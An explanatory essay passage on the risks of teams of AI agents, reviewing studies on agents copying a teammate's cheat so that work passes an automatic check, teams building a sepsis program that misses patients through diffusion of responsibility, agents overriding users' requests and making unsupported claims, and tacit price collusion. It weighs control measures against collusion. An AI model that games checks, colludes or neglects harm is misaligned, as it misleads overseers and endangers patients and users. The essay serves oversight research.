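| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The Qwen-based agent was developed from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The original version of that model hardly ever copied its cheat, while much stronger models from Anthropic and Google usually did. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may fail to copy a cheat either because it is unwilling to or because it cannot work out how to use it.

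The two studies rank the vendors differently. OpenAI's models copied readily in Vaid's experiments, but GPT-5.5 almost never did in this study. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied, but Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the time. The studies tested different model versions and different cheats, so a vendor's name is a poor guide to whether its next model will copy a cheat.

At the dam, a shared list of past forecasts marked "accepted" could teach a second firm's model that a forecast only has to pass the operator's automatic check. This could happen without any agreement between the firms. The operator could hide each firm's accepted work from the other firms, and could test each new version of a model by showing it a bad forecast that had passed.

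### When checking the whole system is nobody's job

Agents can also do harm by leaving a problem for someone else to fix. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams achieved more of their business goals but behaved less ethically. Agents with narrow tasks tended to lose sight of ethical limits on the whole project, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

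Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their main test, a single agent or a team of nine had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

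No program could do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even treating only 27 of the patients with sepsis and discharging the other 73 would cost (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

Teams of agents usually accepted more harm than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second test, where agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator could not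 have predicted the size of the gap from how capable the model was or how well it behaved alone.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much each change to the team improved sepsis detection, with and without adjusting for those three behaviours.

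| Alternative to the ordinary team | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the advantage came from testing the whole program and fixing what was wrong. The manager's document setting out safety requirements for the whole system seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious. This evidence is weaker than a randomised test of the three behaviours would be, and the model used to read the transcripts had access to each program's results. For the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only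 with Opus 4.7.

These teams shared a model, a manager and a set of files, so dividing the work was enough to cause the problem, even without separate ownership. Separate companies might do worse, since each can cite the limits of its own contract, much as the suppliers and agencies involved in the Minab strike could each blame another step in the process.

The most useful remedy, a safety lead, fits poorly with separation of duties. The lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the finished program, and was allowed to change anyone's work. Accountants try not to give one person such broad power. Weaker versions did not work reliably. In the sepsis test, neither asking programmers to report concerns to the manager nor using reviewers who could only send work back for changes closed the gap.

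The dam's operator could try to keep both kinds of protection by making one engineer responsible for the result of the whole chain. This engineer could inspect all three firms' systems and order tests and corrections, but could not move the gates alone. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with this mix of powers. The engineer could also become the weak point if nobody else checked the whole chain, so the operator would still want an outside audit.

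### One agent for everyone or one for each user

In that study, all the agents worked for the same client. Agents from separate firms would have different clients, which is closer to the situation *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) examined. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In one scenario, four users shared a budget of 100 million tokens of model output, but their jobs needed 288 million. Either one coordinator agent acted for everybody, or each user had their own agent. In some versions, the separate agents could exchange messages.

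Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings, and without messages they failed completely in two. Messages narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the remaining gap varied with the model and the setting.

The clearest results come from a setting where personal assistants placed a group order or made a joint booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents that could send messages. In 94–99% of cases where the team completed the order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But that agent had read the message before placing the order only 47–67% of the time. It honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it had read the message and 19–36% of the time when it hadn't.

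Agents also undid one another's work. In at least 65% of team runs with each of the four models tested, an agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. An agent made an unsupported claim about someone in 58% of team runs with Claude Opus 5 and 53% with Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 itself judged both behaviours. Paliskara and colleagues did not compare its judgments with human ones or establish that either behaviour caused the poor results.

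To find a remedy, they reran orders that had failed. Some succeeded the second time by luck, so the first row shows the results of rerunning them without changes.

| Change before the rerun | Request honoured, Claude Opus 5 | Request honoured, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a team lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent cannot place the order until it has read all its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

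Appointing a lead made almost no difference here, although it helped in some of the study's other settings. This lead controlled only the final step, and a lead who has not read the messages can place the wrong order as easily as anyone else. Srinivasan's safety lead, by contrast, was responsible for the whole result.

At the dam, firm C's model might act before reading a correction from firm B. The operator could block any gate movement until C's model has received B's latest forecast and all outstanding warnings. This block would also need a time limit so that a broken connection could not keep the gates shut.

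A single coordinator avoids these problems because it has everyone's information and can weigh all the requests together. This also means that nothing outside it would catch an error or a deliberate deception. *Worse Together* measures how much cooperation a group can lose by giving up a coordinator, but not how much protection it might gain.

### Mixed teams in a survival game

If agents from different developers had more trouble working together, they might also have more trouble colluding. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whether they have more trouble working together. In the benchmark, three agents with different roles explore a game world, gather materials, build things and fight. An agent can do some tasks alone, but others require several agents to act at the same moment, or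 one agent to finish within a short time what another has started.

The researchers tested six mixed teams on the hardest setting. They compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each model played in a team of its own copies. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible reward, and the table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Models in the team | Developers | Base tasks | Coordination tasks |
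|---|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of Gemma 4 | Google | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 | Google, OpenAI | +2.0 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 | Google, OpenAI, Alibaba | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 | OpenAI, Google, Alibaba | +1.8 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two sizes of Gemma 4 | Google | −0.1 | −6.9 |
| The same three models in different roles | Google | +1.0 | −3.3 |

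All six mixed teams coordinated less well, by an average of 3.3 points, though five of them did better on the base tasks. Only three of the teams combined models from different developers, and their coordination scores fell by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 3.8 for the all-Google teams. The study therefore provides no evidence that mixing developers makes coordination harder than mixing models from one developer.

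The models' roles also affected coordination. The team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner. That difference is larger than the average loss from mixing models. Tessera and colleagues treat the result as initial evidence because they tested only six teams, most of which played ten games each.

Some of the loss may also come from the way the comparison works. Suppose a task succeeds only if two agents both do their part, and one model does so 40% of the time and another 10%. Two copies of the first model succeed 16% of the time and two copies of the second 1%, an average of 8.5%. A mixed pair succeeds only 4% of the time, even if the two models understand each other perfectly. In general, if the models do their part with probabilities p and q, the average for the matched pairs exceeds the mixed pair's rate by

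(p² + q²)/2 − pq = (p − q)²/2,

which is positive whenever the models differ in reliability. A fall in the coordination score need not mean that the models had trouble working with strangers.

Blocking messages affected coordination more than mixing models did. When the agents could not communicate, the coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% for a team of Gemini agents and from 8.8% to 3.8% for a team of Gemma agents. Restricting messages might therefore hinder unwanted coordination more than buying models from several developers would, though neither team's score fell to zero.

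### Harder cooperation and harder collusion

Honest teamwork and collusion can require some of the same abilities, such as understanding another agent's plan and acting at the right time. Two models that struggle with this on an assigned task might also struggle to carry out a complicated secret plan. The game is therefore some evidence for using mixed teams, but only against schemes that depend on those abilities.

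Many harmful schemes need little coordination. Two agents can both leave a fault unreported without acting at the same time, and an agent can copy a teammate's cheat just by reading the teammate's code. In the pricing experiments, Gemini and Claude agents kept prices high together without exchanging messages. Even models that cooperate badly can miss the same flood because they share a blind spot.

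The game also measures what agents can do when instructed to cooperate. Collusion depends as well on whether they are inclined to collude, whether they expect others to join and how they weigh the risk of being caught. A pair's skill at joint tasks may therefore not predict whether the two models will protect each other or report violations.

Practice could also narrow the gap. Tessera and colleagues gave the models no training in the game, while firms on a long contract would deal with one another for years. The agents on OpenAI's message board developed shared signals for pausing work and vetoing plans within days, although they still interfered with one another.

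Finally, a small drop in the average success rate offers little protection against a scheme that needs to succeed only once. Suppose matched agents would succeed in 10% of attempts at a forbidden joint action and mixed agents in 7%. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 99.5% for the matched agents and 97.3% for the mixed ones. The operator would lose some honest cooperation every day to reduce that risk by about two percentage points.

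A more direct experiment would give matched and mixed teams two versions of the same task, one that instructs the agents to cooperate and one that forbids cooperation but gives them a higher score if they cooperate anyway. If mixing models reduced forbidden cooperation much more than assigned cooperation, an operator would have a good reason to accept a less efficient team.
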